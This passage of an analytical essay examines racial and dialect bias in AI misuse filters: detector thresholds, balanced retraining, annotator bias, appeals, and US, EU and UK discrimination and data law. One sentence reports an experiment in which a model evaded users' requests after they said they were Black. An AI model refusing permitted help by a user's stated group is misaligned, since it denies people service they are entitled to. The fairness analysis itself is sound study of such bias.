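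Such a detector is a poor guide to race because some African Americans do not speak the dialect and some people of other races do, according to *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017). The dialect also varies by region, and *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf language tools consistently do worse on it. According to the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a detector trained on Twitter may have learned the same negative word associations as the toxicity filters it is meant to correct. It might then label rude standard English as dialect, and abuse by people who do not speak the dialect would be judged by the laxer threshold.

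An operator can correct a penalty on dialect without knowing anyone's race. The detector only has to recognise the dialect, and the operator can delete the result after scoring each text, so that the system doesn't store what would amount to a guess about the user's race.

Suppose the detector recognises 80% of dialect texts and mislabels 5% of other texts as dialect. The operator uses a threshold of 2.145 for texts labelled as dialect and 1.645 for the rest. Harmless standard English has a 1.6% risk of a flag at the higher threshold. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's scores, the false positive rates are

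0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 12.6% ≈ 6.5% for dialect texts, and

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 1.6% ≈ 4.8% for other texts.

The gap shrinks from 7.6 percentage points to 1.7, so an imperfect detector is still useful here. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) identifies conditions on the errors in group labels under which Hardt and colleagues' method of equalising error rates still reduces bias.

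The operator could close the remaining gap by raising the threshold for detected dialect to about 2.41. Both averages would then be 4.8%, which would look fair. But the filter would flag 2.8% of the harmless dialect texts that the detector recognises and still flag 12.6% of the one in five that it misses, because the higher threshold would not apply to them.

If dialect is rare, most of the texts that get the laxer threshold won't be in dialect. When 2% of all texts are in dialect, the detector labels 6.5% of texts as dialect, and three-quarters of those are in standard English. If the detector's mistakes are random, the filter catches 44% of the breaches among the mislabelled texts instead of 64%, which lowers its overall detection rate for standard English by only one percentage point. The loss would be larger if the detector mislabelled abusive texts more often than other texts.

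A yes-or-no label also hides how much dialect a text contains. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) measure "dialect density", the concentration of features such as "ain't" and the habitual "be". If a text has half the usual density and the filter therefore adds 0.25 to its score, its risk of a false flag is 8.1% under the lower threshold and 2.9% under the higher one. A threshold that rises gradually with density would be 1.895 for this text, and the risk would be 5%.

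### Who in the group is harmed

Setting the threshold by each text's dialect rather than by group matters even more if some members of the group never write in dialect. Suppose only 40% of the group write in dialect, and the filter wrongly flags 10% of their harmless texts. It flags 2% of harmless texts by the other members, the same rate as for people outside the group. The group's average false-flag rate is then 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%.

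An operator who knows everyone's group but not their dialect could raise the threshold for the whole group until its average risk fell to 2%. If the scores follow the same bell curve as before, dialect writers would still face a risk of about 4.1%, twice that of people outside the group. The other members' risk would fall to about 0.6%, although the filter was never unfair to them. An audit that compared only the two groups' averages would not reveal any of this.

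A threshold keyed to dialect would lower dialect writers' risk of a false flag to 2% and leave everyone else's unchanged. It would also help dialect speakers outside the group, who face the same misreading.

The correction also has to address the specific sign of group membership that raises the risk. In Haq and Saldías's experiment, a model evaded some users' requests after they said they were Black. Adjusting for dialect would have done little to help them.

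### Retraining on balanced data

An operator who removes the penalty from the classifier itself doesn't have to recognise dialect in users' texts. Kim and colleagues, who audited filters for image generators, also tested whether more dialect in the training data would remove the bias. They took the small language model that the filter NSFW-T is based on and trained it on their own prompts in six varieties of English. They kept all versions of a prompt together in either the training or the test data, so the model was never trained on a test prompt in another dialect.

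The researchers compared three ways of training on unbalanced data, keeping the total amount of data fixed while varying the share in standard English. Ordinary training draws examples at random and minimises the average error. Balanced sampling draws equally, on average, from 12 groups, one for each combination of variety and harmful or harmless content, so the few dialect prompts are repeated many times. GroupDRO adds a worst-group objective, which trains the model to reduce the error of whichever group currently has the highest error.

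The table shows the average difference in false positive rates between each dialect and standard English, over ten training runs.

| Share in standard English | Training method | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 11.47 points |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 5.24 points |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling | 3.00 points |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling and worst-group objective | 2.93 points |
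| 99% | Ordinary | 0.12 points |
| One-sixth | Ordinary | 0.00 points |

At 99.5%, balanced sampling accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The worst-group objective adds only 0.07 points, probably because balanced sampling already gives each group equal weight. But the results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 5.6 to 6.8 points, so even the gain from balanced sampling could be due to chance. The comparison between no dialect and equal shares is much stronger evidence that exposure matters.

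Very few dialect prompts were enough. The training set held roughly 4,150 prompts, so a 0.5% share is about 20 dialect prompts, or four per dialect, and a 1% share is about 40. Real training data may contain an even smaller share. Haq and Saldías cite an estimate by Deas and co-authors that African American Language makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets for training language models.

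The experiment probably makes the problem look easier than it is. It covered one classifier, and a language model wrote the dialect in both the training and the test prompts. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites evidence that such synthetic dialect understates the effects of real dialect. The harmless prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a collection of risky prompts, so the classifier may have learned to tell the sources apart. With balanced data it was almost never wrong, but operators can't expect that accuracy on real traffic.

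Extra dialect data can also lower accuracy on standard English, according to the same paper. The paper criticises another approach, translating dialect into standard English before a model processes it, for erasing the dialect. That objection matters less for a filter, which could score a translated copy and leave the user's text unchanged. But a translator can change the meaning, and those mistakes would carry over into the filter's scores.

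### Group data used only in training

Balanced sampling uses group labels during training, but the finished classifier does not take them as input. Some lawyers and engineers find this attractive because the classifier applies one rule to everybody. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, object to a family of methods that work this way and push the classifier towards equal outcomes during training. If other information reveals who belongs to the group, the classifier can infer membership and treat people by group anyway. When that information reveals membership only partly, the classifier favours people who look like typical members and can harm members who don't.

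They illustrate this with a simulated employer who has hired people only for their work experience. Women have about 5 years of it on average and men about 11, so the employer hires more men. Women also tend to have longer hair, which never affected hiring. When the researchers trained a classifier to equalise hiring rates without access to anyone's sex, it favoured long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the employer would have hired under the old rule, and accepted some long-haired men with less experience.

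The researchers found the same effect in real applications to a master's programme after relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected to simulate bias. The correction caused 43 new rejections. Five of them were women whose other characteristics, such as country and academic interests, were more typical of male applicants.

Lipton and colleagues also prove that these methods are never more accurate than open group thresholds that accept the same share of each group. The most accurate way to accept a fixed share of a group is to take its highest-ranked members, and a classifier without access to group membership can at best select the same members.

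A misuse filter trained to flag members of two religions at equal rates could make the hair-length mistake by lowering the scores of texts that mention a particular festival. This would not help members who never mention the festival, but it would help people who abuse members over it.

The objection applies less to balanced sampling, though that method also uses group labels. The simulated employer's classifier had to offset a real difference in experience, and it could do so only by using hair length. Balanced sampling doesn't require equal outcomes, and it gives the classifier more chances to learn that a dialect phrase is harmless, which makes its scores more accurate for everyone who uses the phrase. An operator should still check the retrained filter on group members who write in standard English, because a shortcut like hair length would affect their scores.

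### Better labels

More dialect data won't help if annotators have misread it. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. It also reports that simply telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect made them less likely to label it offensive.

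Dorn and colleagues collected labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For the dialect-heavy half, only three African American speakers of the dialect decided the labels. Among tweets labeled as free of anger, a popular emotion classifier detected anger in 60% of the dialect-heavy ones and 25% of the others. The classifiers and the outside annotators both relied more on profanity when judging tweets than the speakers did.

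A filter for threats could easily make the same mistake, even though emotion labels are not misuse labels. Three people can't speak for a whole community, as the researchers acknowledge, and speakers from one region may misread another region's usage. Still, an operator can hire annotators who know a dialect without learning anything about its own users. Better labels also make audits more reliable.

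### More information about the disadvantaged group

A filter can also make mistakes because it has too little information about the requests it scores. Reich, who uses the example of a lender scoring applicants from financial data, proposes "affirmative information", which means gathering more data about the disadvantaged group so that its members' scores reflect their true ability more accurately.

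In the lending experiment, Reich compared affirmative information with lowering the cut-off for less educated applicants. Affirmative information gave these applicants new scores based on a much richer set of survey answers, including food security, family structure and use of social programmes. At every cut-off, borrowers repaid a larger share of loans with the new scores than under the lowered cut-off. Reich then let a simulated lender choose new cut-offs to maximise profit. Lowering the cut-off modestly helped creditworthy people in the less educated group but hurt those in the more educated group. Affirmative information usually helped creditworthy less educated people more and left creditworthy more educated people about as well off as before.

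For a misuse filter, the disadvantaged group is the one with more breaches, and more information would help its harmless members. Reich's formula gives a request's expected score as (1 − *γ*)*μ* + *γa*, where *a* is the request's true harmfulness, *μ* is the group's average, and *γ* is the share of the variation that the data capture. For a harmless request (*a* = 0) from a group with *μ* = 0.4, the expected score is 0.2 when *γ* = 0.5 and 0.04 when *γ* = 0.9.

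Reich names two drawbacks that also apply to misuse filters. First, collecting more data costs money. For a filter it also reduces privacy, since the operator would collect more about people it already flags too often. Second, the method may work less well when the lender approves nearly everyone, and a misuse filter likewise lets nearly everything through. More data spread the scores out, which can push more members of the disadvantaged group past the cut-off even as accuracy improves.

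The operator can ask everyone whose score is close to the threshold a short question about the purpose of their request. This doesn't single out a group or require a record of membership. The harmless members of a misread group would have to answer the question more often than others, but that is a smaller burden than a refusal.

### Review and appeal

Human reviewers can correct false flags without knowing anyone's group, but doing so doesn't necessarily make the risks more equal. Suppose they check every flag in the earlier example and overturn 80% of the false ones in each group. The false positive rates fall from 12.6% and 5% to about 2.5% and 1%. Both groups' risk falls, but dialect writers still face about two and a half times the risk that other writers do.

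If reviewers misread dialect the way some annotators do, and overturn only half of the false flags on dialect texts, the final false-flag rates are 6.3% for dialect texts and 1% for other texts. Review then raises the ratio between the two rates from 2.5 to more than 6. An operator should compare how often reviewers overturn flags on texts in different dialects, and tell reviewers the likely dialect of each text.

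*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes biases that reviewers of appeals could share, but many cases would never reach a reviewer because the user wouldn't appeal. Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2025 show about one appeal for every 20 bans. If wrongly banned users appealed at that rate and always won, 95% of the wrongful bans would stand. Innocent users may well appeal more often, though people who write in a second language or don't trust the company may appeal less. Successful appeals are more valuable as corrected labels for the next round of training, provided the operator keeps in mind that they come from the users most willing to complain.

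### When nothing is left to cancel

Di Bello and colleagues' case for openly using group membership no longer holds once a correction at the source has removed the influence that the group information was meant to cancel. A group-aware threshold then creates a new inequality in risk. If retraining stops dialect from adding 0.5 to the score but the operator keeps the threshold of 2.145 for dialect texts, the filter will flag 1.6% of harmless dialect texts and 5% of other harmless texts. It will also catch 44% of breaches in dialect and 64% of other breaches.

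The operator can drop the group-aware threshold when separate tests on harmless and breaching texts show that membership no longer changes the risk of an error. If retraining removes only part of the effect and dialect still adds 0.1, the threshold for dialect texts should fall to 1.745 until the next version is ready.

Retraining on dialect also does not remove the gap's other causes. In the earlier example with a 1.05-point gap, a perfect correction for dialect would leave the 0.6 points that came from members' greater need to ask about security. The operator would have to reduce that remaining gap by making the filter better at recognising harmless security questions, whoever asks them.

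## What discrimination law requires and forbids

Causal equal protection shares its name with the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution but has different requirements. The clause binds only governments, and most misuse classifiers belong to private companies. When Black and Hispanic video makers sued YouTube over its moderation algorithm, a federal court declined in 2021 to treat the company as part of the state. The court also rejected the argument that YouTube became a state actor by relying on a federal law that protects websites, according to *Court Rejects Lawsuit Alleging YouTube Engaged in Racially Biased Content Moderation* by the law professor Eric Goldman. The plaintiffs had invoked freedom of speech, but equal protection claims also require state action.

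Suppose a city government offers residents a chatbot whose filter wrongly flags 12.6% of harmless messages in a dialect used mostly by Black residents, and 5% of other harmless messages. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a racially disproportionate effect does not by itself violate the Equal Protection Clause. If nobody intended the difference, the filter breaches the moral principle of causal equal protection but not the constitution. If the city then raises the threshold for Black residents, it may satisfy the principle, but it becomes subject to "strict scrutiny" and must show that it used race to serve a compelling interest and went no further than necessary.

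### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

American statutes distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Xiang's *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* describes disparate treatment as intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than another, regardless of intent.

A claimant in a disparate-impact case must first show that a rule produces unequal outcomes. The employer can reply that the job requires the rule, as a fire department might if fewer women pass its lifting test. The claimant then has to show that a less discriminatory rule would serve the same purpose.

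If the law allowed such a claim against a misuse filter, dialect speakers would start with the gap between 12.6% and 5%. The operator would reply that it needs the filter to stop abuse. The speakers could then propose a retrained filter, or a higher threshold for them, that makes fewer mistakes and still stops the abuse. But if the operator sets the threshold by users' race, people of other races can claim disparate treatment, because they would be flagged at scores that don't flag users with the higher threshold.

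Xiang traces the conflict to two views of what discrimination law is for. The anti-classification view holds that the law forbids sorting people by protected traits. The anti-subordination view holds that the law should dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if that means considering group membership. American courts strongly prefer decisions that don't consider protected traits. In 2019 the federal housing department proposed to protect housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they predicted something legitimate and did not use protected traits or close substitutes for them, but it dropped the idea in the final rule. A similar protection for misuse filters could have covered a filter that misreads a dialect, as long as the writer's race was not one of its inputs.

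### Which American statutes protect a refused user

Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin in places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a federal court in Virginia held that online chat rooms are not such places. Title II is therefore unlikely to protect someone whom a chatbot refuses to help.

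Section 1981, which dates from 1866, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts regardless of race. It binds private companies, and a chatbot's terms of service are a contract. The Supreme Court reads "race" to include ancestry and ethnicity, but the statute does not cover sex or religion. Claimants must prove intentional discrimination, and the Court held in *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) that they must also show they would not have suffered the loss but for their race.

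That last test resembles causal equal protection, but it requires intent, so it does not cover most biased classifiers. A company whose filter learned from its training data to flag a dialect more often did not intend that result. Even a company that discovers the disparity and leaves it in place may not be liable. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Court held that intent means acting because of the harm to a group, and that knowing about the harm is not enough.

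State law can offer broader protection. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers all business establishments, including online ones, and protects religion, sex, citizenship and primary language as well as race. A provider that deliberately set a harsher threshold for requests in Russian would therefore face a more direct claim under the Unruh Act than under Section 1981. But the Unruh Act also requires intentional discrimination, except in disability cases.

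Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal financial assistance. It would apply to a federally funded university that runs its own chatbot. A company does not become a recipient merely by selling services to the government at market price.

### Claims of biased moderation in court

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Newman v. Google LLC* (2023) ended the case against YouTube in the trial court. Law Street Media's *Court Dismisses YouTube Content Creators’ Race-Based Discrimination Suit* reports that the Section 1981 claim had already failed in 2021 because the plaintiffs had not pleaded facts that would show intentional discrimination. By their sixth attempt, the plaintiffs were relying mainly on a contract claim. In late 2021, YouTube had added a statement to its guidelines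 that it applies them "to everyone equally", whatever the creator's background.

The judge accepted that a court could enforce this promise and that an algorithm could plausibly discriminate by race, but the plaintiffs had not shown that this had happened to them. Their main evidence compared 32 of their restricted videos with 58 unrestricted ones by users they described as white. Of those 58, 26 came from large corporations, which the plaintiffs counted as white without good reason. One restricted video, a make-up tutorial for impersonating Donald Trump, joked about the Ku Klux Klan, while the two unrestricted tutorials it was compared with did not. A few comparisons were closer, such as those between boxing videos, but the judge wanted to know how YouTube had treated the same users' other videos. Many of the restrictions also predated the promise.

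In *Court Doesn't Expect YouTube to Moderate Content Perfectly*, Goldman welcomes high barriers to such claims because a service of YouTube's size makes millions of mistakes, and any group could hire a statistician to find a statistically significant difference somewhere. Goldman would require direct evidence of discriminatory decisions, and has argued that there is no baseline of unbiased moderation for comparison.

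The warning about statistics is sound, since unequal error rates can have innocent causes. But the claim that no baseline exists is too strong, because a paired test that changes only the dialect of a message provides one. This test also avoids most of the faults the judge found in the plaintiffs' chart. It still would not prove intent. It would be most useful against a company that had promised equal treatment, because a promise can cover unintended results.

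Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is a further obstacle. The 1996 law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and many courts apply it to decisions about removing users' posts. In *Sikhs for Justice v. Facebook* (2015), a California federal court used it to dismiss a Title II claim after Facebook blocked a Sikh group's page in India. In *Hall v. YouTube*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a creator's tort claims under Section 230, and dismissed the contract claims because the creator had not identified a broken promise. The 2021 ruling in *Newman* did not address the dispute over Section 230.

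This law fits chatbots less well, because the user writes the prompt but the company's own model writes the answer. A user whose request is refused by the filter has not asked the company to publish anything, and could argue that it withheld a paid service. The company could reply that it was screening content from a user, as YouTube does. The argument for immunity seems stronger when a company bans someone for uploading an abusive image than when it refuses to answer a biology question.

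### Race-conscious correction after *Ricci* and Harvard

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate would have been promoted. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed the exam sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them, holding that the city had committed disparate treatment without a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

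Some computer scientists concluded from Ricci v. DeStefano that the law forbids developers from correcting a model once they have found a disparity in its results. Xiang thinks this reads too much into the case. The firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the exam, while users rarely invest anything in a particular version of an algorithm. The Court also did not object to the racially balanced panel the city assembled to assess the testing process.

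*Ricci* concerns employment law, so it applies to a chatbot only by analogy. Retraining a classifier for its next release is like designing a better exam, while reversing past bans only for users of one race is like discarding the exam's results after seeing who passed.

The 2023 ruling against Harvard's race-conscious admissions is a greater threat to group-aware thresholds. It rests on the Equal Protection Clause and on Title VI, which applied to Harvard because the university accepts federal money. According to *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court's precedents had recognised only two interests that can justify government use of race: avoiding imminent danger in prisons and remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law. In *Callais*, the Court added compliance with part of the Voting Rights Act as a third, but read that part narrowly and struck down Louisiana's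 electoral map.

A public university that set a higher threshold for Black students' messages would struggle to justify it under either of the older interests. The filter's bias was probably not unlawful, because nobody intended it, so the university would have no past violation to remedy.

Private companies face a similar risk under Section 1981, which protects people of every race. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Fearless Fund, a private investment firm, had probably violated it by offering grants only to businesses owned by Black women. Race-specific thresholds are less exclusionary than grants restricted by race, but they would still give users different terms according to race.

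Unlike admitting a student to Harvard, which had a fixed number of places, letting through one person's harmless message takes nothing from anyone else. In *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments*, Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021) argue similarly that treating Black defendants as if they were white benefits Black defendants as a class and takes nothing from white defendants as a class. They trained a risk classifier on white defendants and adjusted Black defendants' data to match, using a sample of 300,000 people at their arraignments. They also cite legal scholarship for the view that the law does not forbid every use of race. But their paper predates the Harvard ruling, and a government's racial classification is subject to strict scrutiny even if nobody loses by it.

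### Federal policy since April 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The stated reason is that fear of liability pushes organisations to consider race and balance their results.

The first major rule followed in December, when the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) removed a ban on methods that have a discriminatory effect on people because of race, colour or national origin. It also removed a provision that allowed, and sometimes required, recipients of the department's funds to use race to overcome such effects. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) changed its own regulations to match on 11 June 2026. The Education Department followed for schools in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department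 rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

Employment policy moved the same way. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* announced a legal opinion to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the EEOC withdrew two guidance documents, both almost 40 years old, on 30 June 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its main guidelines. However, a legal opinion cannot repeal a statute, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private claims and claims under state law survive.

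Ordinary chatbot users lost little from these changes, since the disparate-impact rules for employers and funding recipients never gave them a claim against a private AI company. The changes may still discourage audits. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. But federal policy has not consistently opposed measurement. Guidance from July 2025 recommended that funding recipients evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria, as Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* points out. It addressed criteria that serve as disguised stand-ins for race, which could include a dialect threshold adopted to favour Black users.

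### Can causal reasoning reconcile the two?

Xiang argues that a causal approach could make bias correction compatible with American law. Statutes commonly define discrimination as a decision made "because of" a protected trait, and a correction that cancels the trait's influence also aims to prevent such decisions. One could therefore call the correction race-neutral even though the developer used data on race to make it.

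In one of Xiang's examples, a company's managers used to promote women less often than equally qualified men. The company models how managers decided about men, applies that model to the women's records, and trains its promotion algorithm on the corrected history. The company uses sex to correct the data, but the finished algorithm does not need it as an input. For a misuse classifier, the equivalent would be to relabel dialect texts as annotators would have labelled them in standard English, and then retrain the classifier.

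The argument works less well for a threshold that depends on the user's race. In the earlier case, a dialect adds 0.5 to every score, and the operator uses a threshold of 2.145 for members of the group and 1.645 for everyone else. If a non-member writes a harmless message in standard English that scores 1.9, the filter flags it. The filter would not have flagged the same message from a member, so on that comparison the writer's race is a but-for cause of the flag.

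That depends on what we imagine changing. If the operator had believed that the writer was a member, the higher threshold would have applied and the filter would not have flagged the message, so on this reading the threshold discriminates. If the writer had instead grown up as a member and written in the dialect, the message would have scored 2.4 and the filter would have flagged it anyway, so race made no difference. The corrective threshold looks neutral only under this second reading, but Xiang considers perceived race more relevant to discrimination law, partly because nobody can say how a whole life would have gone.

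A threshold set by the dialect of each text avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the operator believes about the writer's race. A white writer who uses the dialect gets the higher threshold too. A court could still find disparate treatment if the operator chose dialect as a proxy for race. The operator's best evidence against that would be a test showing that texts in the dialect are less likely to involve a breach than other texts with the same score.

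Xiang relies on *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), in which the Supreme Court required a robust causal link between a defendant's policy and a disparity. Causal equal protection, by contrast, is violated only if group membership affects the risk of error. Suppose a filter is more likely to flag messages on a topic that one group discusses more often only because of a local employer. The filter causes unequal flags, so the Court's requirement could be met, but membership does not affect anyone's risk.

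Xiang acknowledges in a footnote that the same judgment urges courts to prefer race-neutral remedies. That caveat matters more since the Harvard and *Callais* rulings than it did when Xiang wrote. The causal argument is still a good defence of audits and retraining, but it only weakly supports setting different thresholds by race.

### The European Union

Under European law, a rule's effects alone are much more likely to make it unlawful. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers services available to the public, including those of private companies. It defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral rule that puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A separate directive covers sex discrimination. No EU directive protects religion outside employment, though many national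 laws do. The race directive also excludes different treatment based on nationality.

The Court of Justice's *CHEZ* ruling of 2015 shows how this might apply to a filter. A Bulgarian electricity company put its meters about six metres up in a mainly Roma district, and under two metres up elsewhere, because some people in the district had tampered with meters. Residents who had done nothing wrong could not read their own. The Court held that this could be direct discrimination if ethnicity was the reason for it. Otherwise it could be indirect discrimination, and the company would have to show that no less harmful method would work. A chatbot provider that screened everyone from a Roma district more strictly would face the same tests.

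A filter that misreads a minority's dialect could be unlawful under this test even if the provider did not intend to discriminate. The provider could argue that the filter is needed to stop misuse, but that defence is weaker if retraining would remove the bias at reasonable cost. Raising the flagging threshold for members of an ethnic group is also risky, because it treats other people less favourably on the basis of ethnicity. That is direct discrimination, for which the directive allows no general justification. Member states may permit positive action to offset disadvantages, so the provider would need a basis in national law for the higher threshold.

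Data protection law limits what a provider can know. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, with listed exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the ban covers sensitive facts that someone can infer from other data. Guessing ethnicity from names therefore needs an exception, and detecting a dialect may need one too.

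The AI Act's exception for detecting and correcting bias originally covered only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. A chatbot's misuse classifier is not usually classed as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the exception to other AI systems and models. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

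The new Article 4a lets providers use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It does not oblige them to look for bias. Several of its conditions affect the methods in the last two sections:

- Other data, including synthetic data, must be unable to do the job. A provider would have to consider paired tests with artificial dialect first, and could argue that these understate the effects of real dialect.
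- No outside party may receive the sensitive data. That makes it hard to send users' names to another company's model for a guess at their ethnicity.
- The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

An audit followed by retraining fits these conditions well, but a threshold that depends on each user's ethnicity does not, because the provider would need that data for as long as it used the threshold. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process on 1 July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

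The Digital Services Act regulates what happens after a flag. Services that host users' content must give reasons when they remove content or suspend an account for breaking their rules, and must disclose any automated decision. Online platforms, which spread content to the public, must also offer an internal appeal that isn't decided by automation alone. These rules are meant for cases like Discord's mistaken bans.

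Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a chatbot that stores conversations and files may count as a hosting service, and its provider would then have to give banned users reasons. The duty to offer an appeal probably does not apply to private chats, because they do not spread content to the public. Switching a user to a weaker model once may not count as a suspension. The act also requires many services to report the accuracy and likely error rate of automated moderation, and the largest platforms must report these figures for each official EU language. The figures could show that a filter handles Bulgarian badly, but they would not show whether it misjudges Roma users who write in Bulgarian.

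### The United Kingdom

The Equality Act 2010 likewise bans direct and indirect discrimination by providers of services to the public. It protects religion and sex as well as race, and defines race to include nationality. If a provider refuses to serve someone in Britain because they hold a foreign passport, they therefore have a claim that they would not have under the EU directive, unless another law requires the refusal.

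In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court considered a civil service exam that older and ethnic-minority candidates failed more often, for reasons nobody could identify. It held that claimants do not have to explain why a rule puts their group at a disadvantage, though the employer can still justify the rule. An observed gap between groups in a filter's results could therefore be enough to require a justification, even if no one can draw the causal graph behind it.

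The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, subject to safeguards. This permission does not cover decisions about a particular person, so a provider may use it to check whether its filter treats two groups differently, but not to choose an individual user's threshold.

### What a provider may do

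| | Measure the gap | Retrain | Threshold by a text's dialect | Threshold by a user's race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | yes, within state privacy law | yes | probably, if it corrects a measured error | high legal risk |
| European Union | yes, with strict safeguards on sensitive data | yes | probably, with a legal basis for any sensitive data | unlawful without support in national law |
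| United Kingdom | yes, under the equality-monitoring rule | yes | probably, if proportionate | unlawful unless it qualifies as positive action |

In the United States, no general federal law stops a private company from asking volunteers for their race, but many states require consent before a company processes such data. Xiang reports that many companies do not collect it because they fear liability. These companies can begin with paired tests, which need no information about real users.

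Retraining on better data is the legally safest correction everywhere, because the finished classifier applies one rule to all users. In the EU and the UK, retraining may become necessary in practice, because a provider that knows of an inexpensive remedy will find it hard to justify keeping the biased version. American law generally doesn't put this pressure on the provider of a private chatbot. The provider can lawfully leave an unintended racial gap in place, and takes on more legal risk if it corrects the gap with a threshold based on race.

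## Whether equal risks of error are enough to justify uneven flags

A provider may remove every unfair influence from its classifier and still flag one group more often than another, because members of that group break the rule more often. It could defend the difference as follows:

1. The filter flags one group more often than the other.
2. The whole difference comes from true status, since membership does not change anyone's risk of a wrong decision.
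3. Therefore the difference wrongs nobody.

Causal equal protection requires equal risks of error. Concluding that equal risks justify uneven flags also requires assuming that a filter can wrong people only by exposing them to unequal risks, but it can wrong them in several other ways.

### Where the difference in flags comes from

Suppose 1% of the first group's requests breach the rule and 3% of the second group's do. In both groups the filter catches 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and setting membership by intervention leaves these rates unchanged. (Without that condition, equal rates could conceal a bias, as they did with the biased jury.)

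| Share of all the group's requests | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that the filter flags | 0.80% | 2.40% |
| Harmless requests that the filter flags | 0.99% | 0.97% |
| All flags | 1.79% | 3.37% |

The second group gets nearly twice as many flags, but a slightly smaller share of its requests is falsely flagged, because slightly fewer of them are harmless. Someone falsely flagged in that group would have faced the same 1% risk in the first group. If the second group's flags were cut to 1.79% without changing its false flags, the classifier would catch only 27% of the group's breaches instead of 80%. The provider is right not to give up that much detection to equalize the totals.

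Staff who knew only that one group had twice as many flags might still start to distrust all its members, even though 97% of the group's requests are harmless. If that distrust affected later decisions, the risks of error would no longer be equal.

### A rule that targets one group's habits

Many migrants send money home through hawala, a network of brokers who pass on payments without a bank transfer. Criminals also use it to launder money. Suppose a provider forbids all help with hawala. In the second group, 2% of requests come from people who want to support their relatives this way. Nobody in the first group asks about it, so these requests account for the whole difference between the base rates of 1% and 3%.

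Under the provider's rule, flags on these requests are correct, and both groups face a 1% risk of a false flag. But suppose we count a request as a breach only if the answer would help someone launder money. Both groups then have a base rate of 1%, and the second group's false positive rate is

(97% × 1% + 2% × 80%) / 99% ≈ 2.6%.

As in the earlier virology example, the same decisions become unequal once the definition of a breach changes.

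The provider must therefore defend its rule before appealing to true status. It could check whether the rule allows other activities that are just as risky. If the service explains how to send money on prepaid cards, which launderers also use, the ban on hawala looks like a ban on a custom.

A prediction can also mislead when it has the wrong target. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes an algorithm that used patients' past health costs to decide who needed extra care. The American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients' lower costs did not mean they needed less care. An auditor who checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs accurately would have missed the problem.

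### Injustice behind the base rates

Even if the rule is sound, members of a group may break it more often because of an earlier injustice. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, explains why more accurate data would not solve this. Data about people's skills can be accurate and still record the effects of bad schools. Better data would help when the data are wrong, as when sexist managers write women's performance reviews.

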